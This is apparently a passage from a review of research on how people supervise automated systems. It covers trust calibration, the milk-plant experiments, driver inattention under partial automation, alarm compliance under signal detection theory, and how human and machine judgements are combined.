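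This experiment had the kind of standard that Moray and Inagaki wanted. For each fault, the researchers knew which readings a person needed to verify the diagnosis, and they counted how many of these each participant looked at. Both groups checked too few, although participants who had seen the aid fail in training checked significantly more than the others. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, most participants did not follow it, and those who did tended to be the ones who had checked least.

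Later work suggests that the type of error in training matters. Sauer, Chavaillaz and Wastell (2016), in *Experience of automation failures in training*, trained 45 people with a repair system that either was fully reliable, sometimes missed faults or sometimes misdiagnosed them. In a test a week later, all of them met both kinds of failure. People who had trained with a system that missed faults were very likely to follow a wrong diagnosis. They had learned to look for faults that the machine had not reported, which is of little use when it reports a fault but names the wrong cause. The training also produced differences in trust, but these disappeared during the test. A hospital training doctors this way should therefore include both missed and wrong diagnoses, and probably repeat the exercise.

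Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of what the Act calls automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically on a system's output. A delay that took effect in July 2026 moved the start date of the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

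### Drivers who stop watching the road

Drivers of partially automated cars (SAE level 2) must still watch the road, so many people without professional training now monitor a machine. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) tested whether this is less work than driving and leaves more attention for hazards. The meta-analysis covered 41 studies with 1,482 participants, about half of them on real roads and the rest in simulators.

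They expressed each difference between manual and automated driving in standard deviations, so that 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

| Measure | Difference with automation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload | 0.04 lower | 0.08 higher to 0.15 lower |
| Looking away from the road | 0.51 more | 0.29 to 0.73 more |
| Secondary tasks, such as using a phone | 0.28 more | 0.05 to 0.51 more |

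Drivers' workload was about the same whether they drove or supervised, but the result depended on how it was measured. Drivers rated manual driving as harder than supervising only when they also had a secondary task. Their response times to an extra signal indicated slightly higher workload with automation, although drivers can also respond slowly because they have too little to do.

The finding about glances is the most secure. It held when Vasta and Biondi excluded glances at the instrument panel, which a supervising driver may have good reason to check, and they found no sign of publication bias. The finding about secondary tasks is weaker. Only three samples came from simulators, and they showed a large increase of 0.76, while the on-road studies showed an increase of 0.11 that was not statistically significant. There were also signs of publication bias.

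The average for real roads may hide a change that comes with experience. In one study that Vasta and Biondi include, ten drivers used partial automation for four weeks. They handled their phones more when the system was on, but only in the second part of that period. In another study, drivers who already knew such systems did more secondary tasks when the automation was on, although the group as a whole did not. Many studies also had an experimenter in the car, which might have made drivers hesitate to pick up a phone.

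Moray and Inagaki's objection applies here too, since a driver whose car is keeping its lane may be able to look away a little more often without extra risk. One possible standard comes from American guidelines for in-car devices, which advise that a single glance away from the road should generally last no more than two seconds. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 63 metres in that time. But the guidelines were written for drivers who are steering, and nobody has established the right limit for drivers who are supervising.

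In some crashes, the driver had clearly stopped watching. In March 2018, a Tesla Model X with its Autopilot system on steered out of its lane in Mountain View, California, and hit the end of a concrete barrier, killing the driver. The National Transportation Safety Board concluded in 2020 that he had not responded because he was distracted, probably by a game on his phone, and relied too much on the automation. It also blamed Tesla's method of checking drivers' attention, which measured force on the steering wheel. This can detect a hand on the wheel but not where the driver is looking.

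In a later investigation of Autopilot that ended in 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration found the same pattern in many crashes. In 59 of them, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds before the impact, and in 19 of those for ten seconds or more. An attentive driver would usually have had time to brake or steer. Because these figures cover only crashes, they can't show how often drivers using Autopilot stop watching the road.

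### Separating disengagement from lowered vigilance

A camera aimed at the driver's face can show whether the eyes are on the road, but an operator can look straight at a display and take in little of it. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) looked for subtler signs in the eyes that would distinguish two states that usually occur together. In disengagement, a person withdraws attention from a task that requires nothing of them for a while. In lowered vigilance, general alertness declines over a long session.

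Twelve volunteers spent about 90 minutes watching a simple aircraft display on which the altitude, speed, heading and flaps constantly wavered. Occasionally, the autopilot made a larger change to one of them. The volunteers had to judge whether the autopilot's action was correct, meaning that the change went in the same direction as the last large one. The wait between large changes ranged from 8 to 92 seconds. Ficarella and colleagues treated long waits as a cause of disengagement, and time since the start of the session as a cause of lowered vigilance.

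After longer waits, people responded more slowly. In the four seconds before the change, their eyes had jumped from place to place less often and paused longer at each. As the session went on, they blinked more often and for longer, and their eyes paused more briefly at each place. The opening between their eyelids also seemed to narrow, but this result became uncertain when the analysis allowed for people changing differently over time.

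The two patterns are distinct, but they may not correspond to the two mental states. Responses did not slow over the session, so the evidence for lowered vigilance comes only from eye measurements. The researchers also excluded trials without a response, about 10% of the total, although a missed change is often the most important failure in real supervision. Gouraud and colleagues, who asked people what they were thinking about, found more blinking when minds had wandered but no difference in the length of pauses. If a long wait leads to disengagement through mind wandering, the two studies should have found more similar signs.

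An alarm based on these measures would not yet be very useful. A statistical classifier could use the eye movements before a change to predict whether the response would be slow or fast with at most 56% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. An alarm would give so many wrong alerts that the operator would soon have to monitor it as well.

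## Trust and how well it matches the machine's ability

How closely an operator watches a machine depends partly on trust. In the best-known experiments, people running a simulated milk plant checked less often on the automatic controllers they trusted than on the ones they distrusted. That is sensible if the trusted controllers are better. Psychologists have therefore asked where trust comes from, how it affects what operators do, and how well it matches what the machine can do.

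### From belief to reliance

The most cited account of how trust affects the use of automation is Lee and See's 2004 review. They borrowed a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape an attitude (here, trust), the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour. Suppose a dairy operator believes that an automatic controller has kept a pump's flow steady all week, so she trusts it. She therefore intends to leave it on while she deals with a faulty heater, and she does so. She then updates her beliefs based on the flow she sees, and the sequence starts again.

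Other influences affect every step. Some of her beliefs may come from colleagues rather than from the controller itself. In one experiment that Lee and See describe, people responded more slowly to warnings when many were false, but gossip that understated the rate of false alarms counteracted this slowing. When she forms an intention, she also considers her workload, the risk, the effort of switching the controller on and her confidence in her own skill. She may intend to use the controller but not have time to set it up. Operators also sometimes accept worse results for a while to find out how a machine behaves. Such influences may explain why reliance can differ from trust, as it seemed to among the busy operators Sinaiko observed.

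Lee and See think trust matters most when a machine is too complex to understand fully and no procedure covers the situation. An operator can then reason from the evidence, or judge the machine by its category, such as its maker's reputation. But Lee and See argue that feelings influence trust more than either. One man told the researcher Shoshana Zuboff that he used to judge a boiler by its sound and the colour of its fire, and felt uncomfortable once computer control took him away from them. His discomfort could have made him distrust the new system even if it ran the boiler well.

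### Misuse, disuse and the feedback trap

Misuse means relying on a machine for something it can't do well enough, while disuse means rejecting a machine that would have done the job well. The officers of the Royal Majesty misused their GPS receiver. Lee and See's example of disuse is paper mill operators who rejected automatic controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

Disuse can sustain itself. If the dairy operator sees the controller fail in its first week, she may switch to running the pump by hand. Engineers might then fix the fault, but with the controller off she won't see the improvement, so her distrust will last even though it was reasonable only when it formed. Someone with slightly more initial trust might have left the controller on, seen it improve and come to trust it more. Lee and See suggest that this feedback helps to explain why people with similar initial attitudes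 can end up using a machine all the time or not at all.

An operator who doesn't use a machine has trouble learning how good it is, and this problem is worst for machines that carry out actions. An operator can ignore a system that highlights possible targets on a screen and still notice how often it is right, but can see how well a pump controller works only when it is running the pump. A designer could reduce the problem by showing, while the operator runs the pump by hand, what the controller would have done.

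### What trust rests on

Lee and See distinguish three kinds of information that can support trust. Performance is what the machine does and has done, including how reliable it is. Process is how it works and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether the operator is using it as they intended. The dairy operator might trust the controller because the flow has been steady, because she understands how it adjusts the pump, or because the manufacturer designed it for milk.

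Trust that rests on only one of these is fragile. If she knows only that the flow has been steady, one bad hour removes her whole reason for trusting the controller. If she also understands how the controller works, she may see that a blocked sensor caused the trouble and that the controller will work again once she cleans the sensor.

Purpose is often the easiest to learn about, since a manual can describe it before anyone uses the machine. But people can also misjudge it. Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, warn that workers tend to assume a machine's designers meant to keep them safe, even if the designers never considered their safety.

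Researchers disagree about whether trust develops in a fixed order. Bonnie Muir expected people to trust a machine first because it was predictable, then because it was dependable, and only later out of faith. When she and Neville Moray tested this, they found the reverse order. Lee and See explain the result by noting that participants had read a description of the machine's purpose before they saw it work. They argue that trust depends on the information available at the time, so they expect no fixed order.

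Later replications support their caution about a fixed order. In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, Jieun Lee (2020) repeated the milk-plant task twice and tested drivers of a partially automated car in a simulator. Dependability was generally the best predictor of trust throughout.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is how closely an operator's trust matches what the machine can do. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the machine's ability, which can lead to misuse, and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it, which can lead to disuse. Resolution is how finely an operator's trust varies with the machine's ability. Good calibration can occur with poor resolution, and vice versa.

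Suppose an operator uses a machine's three modes equally often, and we express trust as the percentage of its answers the operator expects to be correct.

| Mode | Correct answers | Operator A expects | Operator B expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 77% | 85% |
| 2 | 80% | 77% | 70% |
| 3 | 55% | 77% | 45% |

The machine is right about 77% of the time overall, so operator A's trust is accurate on average, but it doesn't help A choose between modes. Operator B underestimates every mode but ranks them correctly.

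Suppose both operators are right 75% of the time when they work by hand, know this, and use a mode only if they expect it to do better. Operator A uses all three modes and gets about 77% of answers right. Operator B uses mode 1 and does the other work by hand, which gives about 82%. The best choice is to use modes 1 and 2 and do only mode 3's work by hand, which gives about 83%. So A misuses mode 3, which lowers accuracy by about 6 percentage points, and B disuses mode 2, which lowers it by about 1.

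Operator B's pessimism matters only when it changes a decision. If both operators were right only 60% of the time by hand, B would correctly use modes 1 and 2 and reject mode 3. A would still use mode 3 and do worse than by hand. Trust that looks well calibrated on average can therefore be a poor guide to whether someone will use a machine well.

Specificity is how narrowly trust attaches to a part of the machine or a moment in time. With high functional specificity, an operator has a separate level of trust for each function or mode. With high temporal specificity, trust changes as the machine's ability changes. For example, a driver might trust a lane-keeping system on a dry road but stop trusting it when snow covers the markings. Specificity doesn't guarantee resolution, since an operator could judge the three modes separately and still rate them at 78%, 77% and 76%.

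### The milk-plant experiments

Much of the evidence on how trust changes comes from simulations of a milk pasteurisation plant. Participants ran the plant, chose between automatic and manual control of parts such as the pumps, and rated their trust in the automation. The experimenters could introduce faults and see how the ratings and choices changed.

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, found that trust ratings depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced trust, even if it didn't affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust of one function spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component.

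According to Lee and See, a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large but constant error. An operator can compensate for a pump that always delivers 10% too little by asking for more, but can't correct for an error that keeps changing.

John Lee, who co-wrote the 2004 review, had earlier studied the same kind of plant with Moray. His dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), reports four experiments. When a fault appeared, trust fell over several trials. After the fault had gone, trust recovered gradually and only partly. When a fault continued, trust fell at first but could recover once operators had learned to work around it.

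Lee's second experiment tested whether trust could explain which controllers people used. He also asked them how confident they were that they could control the plant by hand. People tended to use manual control when their self-confidence exceeded their trust in the automatic controllers, and automatic control when the reverse was true.

This makes sense because the operator is choosing between two ways of doing the job. Suppose a fault reduces two operators' trust from 80 to 60 on a scale of 100. An operator whose self-confidence is 40 has good reason to continue using the faulty controller, while one whose self-confidence is 70 should switch to manual control. Trust alone couldn't predict this difference. Similarly, another study found that a navigation aid's mistakes reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one.

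Lee's statistical model accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in the use of three controllers. That is high for a prediction of people's choices, but not all of it can be attributed to trust, because the model also included self-confidence and each person's general leaning towards manual or automatic control. A third experiment produced similar results with different faults, and people's leanings corresponded to their general attitudes to automation.

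Self-confidence can be wrong too. Lee and See cite an experiment in which an automatic aid copied the participants' own behaviour and performed as well as they did, yet they had more confidence in themselves than in the aid. A designer who corrects only people's trust in the machine would leave errors in their self-confidence uncorrected.

Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000), in *The dynamics of trust*, tested whether people treat a human partner as they treat a machine. Participants could hand over a pump to an automatic controller, which some of them believed was another person. Trust was related to delegation in both cases, but more weakly when participants believed the partner was human. This may be because people feel they share responsibility with a human partner but remain fully responsible for what a machine does.

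Jieun Lee's replications make the well-known milk-plant results less certain. In her studies, faults had relatively little effect on trust, and trust could recover after people saw the machine work without errors. Her first replication had only 12 participants, so it can't show that the original findings were wrong, but it gives reason to doubt that every sign of incompetence will damage trust.

### What else influences trust

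Hoff and Bashir (2015) reviewed studies published between 2002 and 2013 and sorted the influences on trust into three layers. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, which may vary with age, culture and personality. Situational trust depends on the circumstances, including workload, risk, mood and self-confidence. Learned trust comes from what a person has heard about the machine beforehand and what they see when using it.

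The layers are useful for deciding what to change. If nurses distrust a new pump because the old model was unreliable, a demonstration may help. If they distrust it only on busy nights, the hospital should look at their workload. But Jieun Lee points out that the layers overlap, because a person's disposition may also affect how dependable they judge a machine to be.

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (2016) roughly estimates how much these influences matter, using comparisons between groups or conditions from 30 studies and correlations from 16.

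| Influences on trust | Difference between conditions, in standard deviations | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.48 | .34 |
| Characteristics of the person | 0.49 | .16 |
| Characteristics of the automation | 0.53 | .41 |

Both overall effects are medium-sized. Differences between machines and differences between people look almost equally important in the comparisons, but not in the correlations. A correlation of .41 corresponds to about 17% of the variation in trust, and one of .16 to about 3%. The comparison figures partly depend on which conditions the experimenters chose, since comparing a very good machine with a very bad one will produce a large effect. There were too few studies of the environment to estimate its effect.

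Reliability may also matter less at work than in the laboratory. In *Understanding Is Key*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) observed experienced railway signallers in four control centres for 90 minutes and asked them about different aspects of trust. The signallers used the same kind of route-setting system as in Balfe and colleagues' simulator experiment. Understanding was the strongest aspect of trust, ahead of reliability and competence.

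This doesn't mean that railway signallers would trust an unreliable system if they understood it. The system had to be highly reliable because safety depended on it, so its reliability probably gave them little reason to differ in how much they trusted it. Their ability to predict its actions varied more, because it did not show which route it would set next. They rarely turned it off. They usually worked alongside it and stepped in to force or block particular decisions, which most laboratory experiments don't allow.

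### When ratings and behaviour disagree

Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, found a case in which trust and reliance did not change together, although they usually should if trust guides reliance. Participants judged whether pictures contained more blue or more orange squares, when the split was only 51 to 49. They answered, saw a computer's recommendation and could then change their answer. Over six blocks of 50 pictures, the computer's accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. The analysis covered 80 people.

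Trust ratings, taken every ten pictures, did not differ significantly between the groups or change significantly over time. Holland and colleagues also measured dependence, defined as how often people switched to the computer's answer when it disagreed with theirs. Dependence did tend to rise as the computer improved and fall as it got worse. The evidence for this is modest, because the difference between the groups' trends was statistically significant but neither trend was significant by itself.

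People may have followed the better computer more often without realising that it was better. A computer that is always right contradicts people only when they are wrong, and in those cases they may already be unsure. One that is right half the time also contradicts many correct answers, which people may hold more firmly. If people accepted the computer's answer whenever they felt unsure, they would rely more on a more accurate computer even if they trusted it no more.

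Holland and colleagues also suspect that participants lacked the feedback they needed to judge their own performance, so the experiment is a weak test of whether experience changes trust. It is better evidence against using behaviour to measure trust instead of asking people about it, or using their ratings to predict exactly what they will do.

Tang, Lu and You (2026), in *From Initial to Situational Automation Trust*, found a similar gap in a driving simulator. They gave 30 young men a trust questionnaire before the men had used the system. Its scores were not reliably related to how the men's monitoring, hazard detection or reaction times differed between partial and full automation. Nor were these three measures closely related to one another. With only 30 people, a correlation had to reach about .36 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.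 The men's trust may also have changed during the drive.

Researchers use the word "trust" for several things. Holland and colleagues asked people to rate one statement, "I can trust the automated detection system". Balfe and colleagues measured nine aspects of trust, including predictability, faith and how much signallers liked the system. An operator who knows exactly when a machine will fail could score high for understanding and low for reliability. Researchers who average the two scores lose a distinction that would help them predict what the operator will do. People also interpret questionnaire wording differently, and a question that suits one kind of robot may make little sense for another.

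Calibration is also difficult to measure because trust ratings usually aren't estimates of how often the machine is right. The example of the three modes avoided this problem by expressing both trust and ability as percentages of correct answers. If a participant moves a slider to 70, this doesn't mean that she expects the machine to be right 70% of the time. A researcher therefore can't conclude that she trusts the machine too little if it is right 80% of the time.

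Resolution is easier to test than calibration, because trust and the machine's ability don't have to be measured on the same scale. If an operator's trust rating rises when the machine improves and falls when it gets worse, her trust is responding in the right direction. Researchers could better measure calibration by asking her how many of the machine's next 100 answers she expects to be right. But this would measure her belief about reliability, which is only part of what Lee and See mean by trust.

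### Trust after an error

Lucas and colleagues argue that users who haven't seen a system's mistakes tend to assume it is perfect, especially if they could benefit from using it. Their example is people who trusted ChatGPT's answers and later found that it had invented sources. In their view, better performance can restore some trust after an error, but not the original blind faith.

Experience after an error can sometimes restore trust completely. Kraus and colleagues (2019), in *The more you know*, studied drivers whose car occasionally issued takeover requests. As Jieun Lee describes the results, trust fell right after a request but continued to grow as the car drove without further errors. Trust in the milk plant may have recovered only partly because a faulty pump controller, unlike a car that requests a takeover, may give no warning. The order of events also matters. Lee and See report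 that people continued to trust a machine less if it started out unreliable, even after it improved.

Much research has looked for ways to repair trust after a robot makes a mistake. Repairing trust is a good aim if the machine has improved or if people overreacted to a minor fault. If the fault remains, restoring the old level of trust would encourage misuse. Lee and See advise designers to aim for appropriate trust instead of greater trust.

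Webb and Hunt (2026) propose in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* that teams aim for sufficient trust, meaning enough for the task at hand. The amount needed changes with the situation. A firefighter may trust a robot enough to let it search an empty building alone, but not enough to let it choose between continuing the search and helping an injured person.

Under this proposal, the team has three options. It can try to increase trust, for example by repairing it after an error. It can reduce trust if the robot is becoming poorly suited to the task. Or it can reduce the amount of trust the task requires by giving a person more control. In the firefighter's case, the robot would hand the decision about the injured person to a human, so nobody would have to trust the robot's moral judgement.

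Giving a person more control is the most useful addition to the older idea of trust repair, because it can be done without changing anyone's mind during an emergency. But someone must have the time and situation awareness to take control, and a rescue team may have few people to spare.

Webb and Hunt also want the system to estimate trust during a mission from signs such as where people look and how closely their movements match the robot's. They have explored the movement measure in an experiment, but the overall proposal is still a framework. The results from Tang and colleagues suggest that such signs may not agree with one another. Even a perfect measure of trust would show only whether the team was willing to rely on the robot. Someone would still have to judge whether the team should rely on it, given the robot's ability and the possible harm.

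## Quantitative models of when to follow the machine

Whether an operator should follow a machine depends on how often it is right and how bad each kind of mistake would be. When the machine gives a simple warning, the operator can in principle calculate whether to follow it. Psychologists judge people's decisions against these calculations.

### Hits, false alarms and base rates

Signal detection theory describes how a person or machine separates real events from background noise. Suppose a sensor in a chemical plant checks for a gas leak once an hour. If there is a leak, the alarm either sounds (a hit) or stays silent (a miss). If there is no leak, it either sounds (a false alarm) or stays silent (a correct rejection).

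How often each of these happens depends on the alarm's sensitivity (d′), which is how well its readings separate leaks from normal air, and its response threshold, which is the reading at which it sounds. Engineers need better sensors or better analysis to raise the sensitivity, but they can move the threshold freely. A lower threshold catches more leaks and produces more false alarms.

Suppose there is a leak in 1% of hours, and the alarm has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. In 10,000 hours there will be 100 leaks, and the alarm will sound for 95 of them. It will also sound in 495 of the 9,900 hours without a leak. So only 95 of its 590 alarms, or about 16%, are real. Its silence is much more reliable, since 9,405 of the 9,410 silent hours, or about 99.95%, have no leak.

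These last two figures are the alarm's positive and negative predictive values. Unlike the hit rate, they depend on how common leaks are (the base rate). If half of all hours had a leak, 95% of the same alarm's warnings would be real. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) points out that dangerous events are usually rare in the real world and that experimenters make them more common. An alarm that people find believable in the laboratory may therefore give mostly false warnings at work.

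### When to act on an alarm

An alarm that is usually false can still be worth obeying. Let p be the probability of a leak. If the operator does nothing, the expected cost is p × C(miss). If she shuts a valve, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C(false action), the cost of a needless shutdown. She should act when the first is larger, which means when

p > C(false action) / [C(false action) + C(miss)]

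If missing a leak is 20 times as bad as a needless shutdown, the operator should shut the valve when the probability of a leak exceeds 1/21, or about 4.8%. After an alarm the probability is 16%, so she should shut the valve, even though there will be no leak about five times out of six. While the alarm is silent the probability is about 0.05%, so she should leave the valve alone.

Engineers can use the same costs to decide where to set the alarm threshold. In the table below, the sensor's sensitivity is fixed, and its readings are assumed to follow a bell curve with the same spread during leaks as in normal air. A needless shutdown costs 1 unit, and the operator obeys every alarm.

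| Alarm setting | Leaks caught | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are real | Cost over 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 99% | 17% | 6% | 1,680 |
| Middle threshold | 95% | 5% | 16% | 595 |
| High threshold | 83% | 1% | 46% | 435 |

Without an alarm, the plant would lose 2,000 units to undetected leaks. It would lose less with any of the three settings, and least with the one that misses the most leaks. If the plant lost 200 times as much from a miss as from a needless shutdown, the middle setting would be best.

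Operators often have a third option, checking whether the alarm is real. A check that always gives the right answer and takes negligible time is worth making if its loss is smaller than the average loss from the better of the other two choices. After an alarm, the average loss from obeying is 0.84 units, so a check is worth making if its loss is below that. During silence, the average loss from doing nothing is only about 0.01 units, so checking is rarely worthwhile. The experiments that Schuler reviewed fit this difference, with people checking 59% of alarms on average but only 35% of silences. However, those figures come from just three articles on alarms and two on silences.

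Schuler's meta-analysis covered 22 studies in which people responded to alarms while working on another task. For every 10 percentage points by which an alarm's predictive value rose, people obeyed it without checking about 7 points more often. This gradual increase does not obviously fit the action rule, under which an operator should ignore all alarms below a certain predictive value and obey all those above it.

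One explanation is probability matching, in which a person obeys an alarm about as often as it is right. If the alarm is usually right and both kinds of mistake are equally bad, this is worse than always obeying. For example, when an alarm is right 70% of the time, obeying a random 70% of alarms gives the right response only 58% of the time, compared with 70% for always obeying.

However, a gradual average can also come from people who each follow a strict rule but have different thresholds. In an experiment by Manzey and colleagues that Schuler describes, most people who couldn't check alarms either obeyed or ignored at least 90% of them. They ignored nearly all alarms only when the alarms were right half the time or less. When people could check, far fewer ignored alarms, though they began to ignore them again when their other task became harder. This looks more like a response to the effort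 of checking than like matching.

### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

Responding to an alarm and responding to its silence are different decisions for an operator. In papers published in 2001 and 2004, the psychologist Joachim Meyer used "compliance" to mean acting when the alarm sounds and "reliance", in a narrower sense of the word, to mean not acting while it is silent.

On his account, an operator who gets false alarms learns that a warning means little, so she responds late or not at all. If the system misses problems, she learns not to take silence as a sign of safety, and she keeps checking the raw readings and neglects her other work. Lowering the warning threshold to prevent misses should therefore leave her freer to do other things but less ready to respond to warnings.

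A 2006 flight simulation by Dixon and Wickens largely supported this. An aid that gave false alarms mainly harmed the monitoring task it was meant to help with, while an aid that missed failures mainly harmed the pilots' other tasks. But in a later experiment by the same group, false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance on the aid's silence, and people with the false-alarm aid did worse on a separate tracking task than people with no aid. One possible reason is that false alarms damage an operator's opinion of the whole machine, since they are hard to overlook, whereas she may never learn of a miss.

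Designing an aid to favor false alarms over misses can improve performance. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, Wickens and Colcombe (2007) had student pilots do a tracking task while watching for conflicts with other aircraft, helped by an aid that warned of conflicts. The pilots did better at both tasks when the aid made four false alarms for every miss than when it made equal numbers of each.

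Some researchers think people are more sensitive to misses than to false alarms. In a simulated chemical plant, Gérard and Manzey found that unchecked compliance fell by about 25% when the alarm's positive predictive value dropped from 90% to 70%. Reliance on silence fell by the same amount when the negative predictive value dropped only from 98% to 93%. But people reacted about equally to both changes relative to the increase in the chance of error, which tripled for alarms (from 10% to 30%) and grew 3.5-fold for silence (from 2% to 7%). Across the studies in Schuler's meta-analysis, reliance on silence changed slightly more steeply with predictive value than compliance did, but the difference was not statistically significant.

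### Can a poor aid be worse than none?

Operators can do worse with an aid than without one, because they may follow its bad advice or waste attention on it. An ideal operator could avoid this loss by ignoring the aid. In 2007, Wickens and Dixon estimated how reliable an aid must be to do more good than harm. They collected 35 comparisons of people working with an imperfect aid and without one, and scored each by whether the aid significantly improved performance, significantly worsened it, or did neither. A straight line fitted to the scores crossed from harm to benefit at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

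The estimate applies to aids like those in the experiments, where the operators could see all the information the machine used and knew the machine could be wrong. A sensor that detects a gas no person can smell might be useful at much lower reliability.

Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, repeated the analysis for the Federal Aviation Administration. They dropped studies without a proper comparison, added newer ones and measured the size of each effect as well as its significance. From 34 comparisons in 12 studies, they estimated the crossing point at 65%. The confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%, so the result is only weak confirmation of the earlier estimate.

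Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse, and both came from the same research group and used very similar flight tasks. Without them, there would be no crossing point to estimate. In the other studies, the aid's effect depended heavily on the task. For example, in an artificial visual search, an aid that was right 67% of the time improved performance by about three standard deviations.

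These analyses define reliability as the proportion of all cases in which the machine is right, a measure that has a serious flaw when events are rare. The gas alarm is right 95% of the time, but a broken alarm that never sounded would be right 99% of the time. Rein and colleagues had this problem when they assessed software that warns air traffic controllers of possible conflicts between aircraft. The software's reliability was above their interval if they counted a large set of aircraft pairs that it had correctly not flagged, and below the interval if they counted none of these pairs.

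The 70% figure is therefore a reasonable warning that weak aids can do harm, but a poor test for approving an aid. A designer would learn more from the predictive values, the consequences of errors and a trial with operators. The trial matters because, as Wickens and Colcombe note, people may keep depending on an aid when they would do better to ignore it.

### Combining two judgements

When a person and a machine both judge the same case, the pair can in theory do better than either alone, because each can correct some of the other's mistakes. If their errors are independent, the best possible sensitivity for the pair is

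d′(pair) = √[d′(person)² + d′(machine)²]

To reach it, the person must combine the strength of both sides' evidence, giving more weight to the more sensitive side. Suppose half of all cases are real events, neither side leans towards yes or no, and the person has a d′ of 1 and the machine a d′ of 2. The table gives the results of several strategies described in research on joint decisions.

| Strategy | Correct answers |
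|---|---|
| The person works alone | 69% |
| Toss a coin to decide whom to follow | 77% |
| Follow the machine as often as it is right, otherwise oneself | 82% |
| Always follow the machine | 84% |
| Average the evidence equally | 86% |
| Weight the evidence by sensitivity | 87% |

The best strategy gains only 3 percentage points over always following the machine, while a careless strategy loses much more than that. A human and machine that are equally accurate can gain more by working together. If both had a d′ of 1.5, each would be right 77% of the time alone, and together they could reach 86%. The gain shrinks if the same cases are hard for both.

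People usually fall short of the best strategy. Schuler describes a 2021 experiment in which Bartlett and McCarley gave people aids that were right between 60% and 96% of the time. The most accurate aids helped most, but people came closer to what an ideal user could have achieved when they used the weaker ones. Bartlett and McCarley thought people were too ready to reject a very good aid because it was not perfect.

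A stricter test compares a person and machine working together with the better of the two working alone. In a 2024 meta-analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that, on average, people working with AI did not pass this test. The same year, *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reported an experiment in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same face. A face-recognition algorithm made them more accurate, and those who trusted it gained more. But the average person with the algorithm still did worse than the algorithm alone, because people failed to correct its mistakes and overruled some of its correct decisions. Those who trusted it were also more likely to accept its errors, so more trust would not have solved the whole problem.

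How much an aid helps also depends on how skilled the person already is. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, a diagnostic aid helped novices detect more but made no significant difference to certified screeners, who were already much better. The evidence that the aid's benefit differed between the groups is borderline (p = 0.06). An aid that helps on average can also do harm in individual cases. In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, people distinguished cancers best when the computer's cue was right and worst when it was wrong, and their unaided performance fell in between.

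A 2025 study, *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, examined whether an aid makes deciding itself more efficient. Participants sorted shapes into two categories with or without a cue. Valid cues left efficiency about the same, although they helped people with difficult shapes. When cues of different reliability came in random order, people's results depended less on the cues' general reliability and more on whether the particular cue was right. An operator who sees several kinds of warning mixed together may therefore have trouble giving each the right weight.

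### Switching between automatic and manual control

The calculations so far treat each decision separately, but operators' opinions and habits change as they work. The milk-plant experiments suggested a simple rule that people use automatic control when they trust it more than they trust themselves. Taken literally, this rule means an operator would switch as soon as one kind of trust exceeded the other.

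Gao and Lee replaced this instant comparison with decision field theory, as Sheridan (2019) mentions in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*. In this theory, a preference builds up over time and a person acts only when it passes a threshold. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the operator's new preference for automatic control each minute is 80% of her old preference plus 20% of her current trust minus her current self-confidence, with the 20% applied to the whole difference. She switches to automatic control when the preference rises above +10 and to manual when it falls below −10.

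Suppose her trust is 80 and her self-confidence is 50, so her preference has settled at +30. A fault then reduces her trust to 30, which makes the difference −20. Her preference falls more slowly, to +20 after one minute and +12 after two, and doesn't pass −10 until the eighth minute. If engineers then repair the fault and her trust recovers to 55, her preference climbs towards the new difference of +5 and stops there, so she continues to work by hand even though she trusts the controller more than herself.

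A model of this kind therefore predicts that operators will switch late and tend to stay with their current mode, which gives another reason why disuse can outlast the fault that caused it. To test this, researchers would have to record when operators switch as well as how often they use each mode, and check whether the same thresholds predict new operators' switches. Sheridan observes that models of trust usually derive their quantities from people's choices or ratings. A close fit to those same choices is then weak evidence that the mechanism is right.

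### Learning from successes and failures

Bayesian models treat trust as an estimate of the machine's reliability that the operator updates after each result. In the simplest version, she tallies successes and failures. Suppose her starting belief is equivalent to having seen ten uses, eight of them successful, so she expects the machine to succeed 80% of the time. A failure on the next use would lower her estimate to 8/11, or about 73%, and a success would raise it to 9/11, or about 82%.

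The failure lowers her estimate by 7 percentage points, while a success would have raised it by only 2. She expects success, so a failure is more surprising and carries more information, even though she is not biased against the machine. Researchers therefore can't conclude that people overreact to errors just because trust falls sharply after one. The fall should be smaller with more experience. If her estimate were based on 80 successes in 100 uses, one failure would lower it by less than 1 point.

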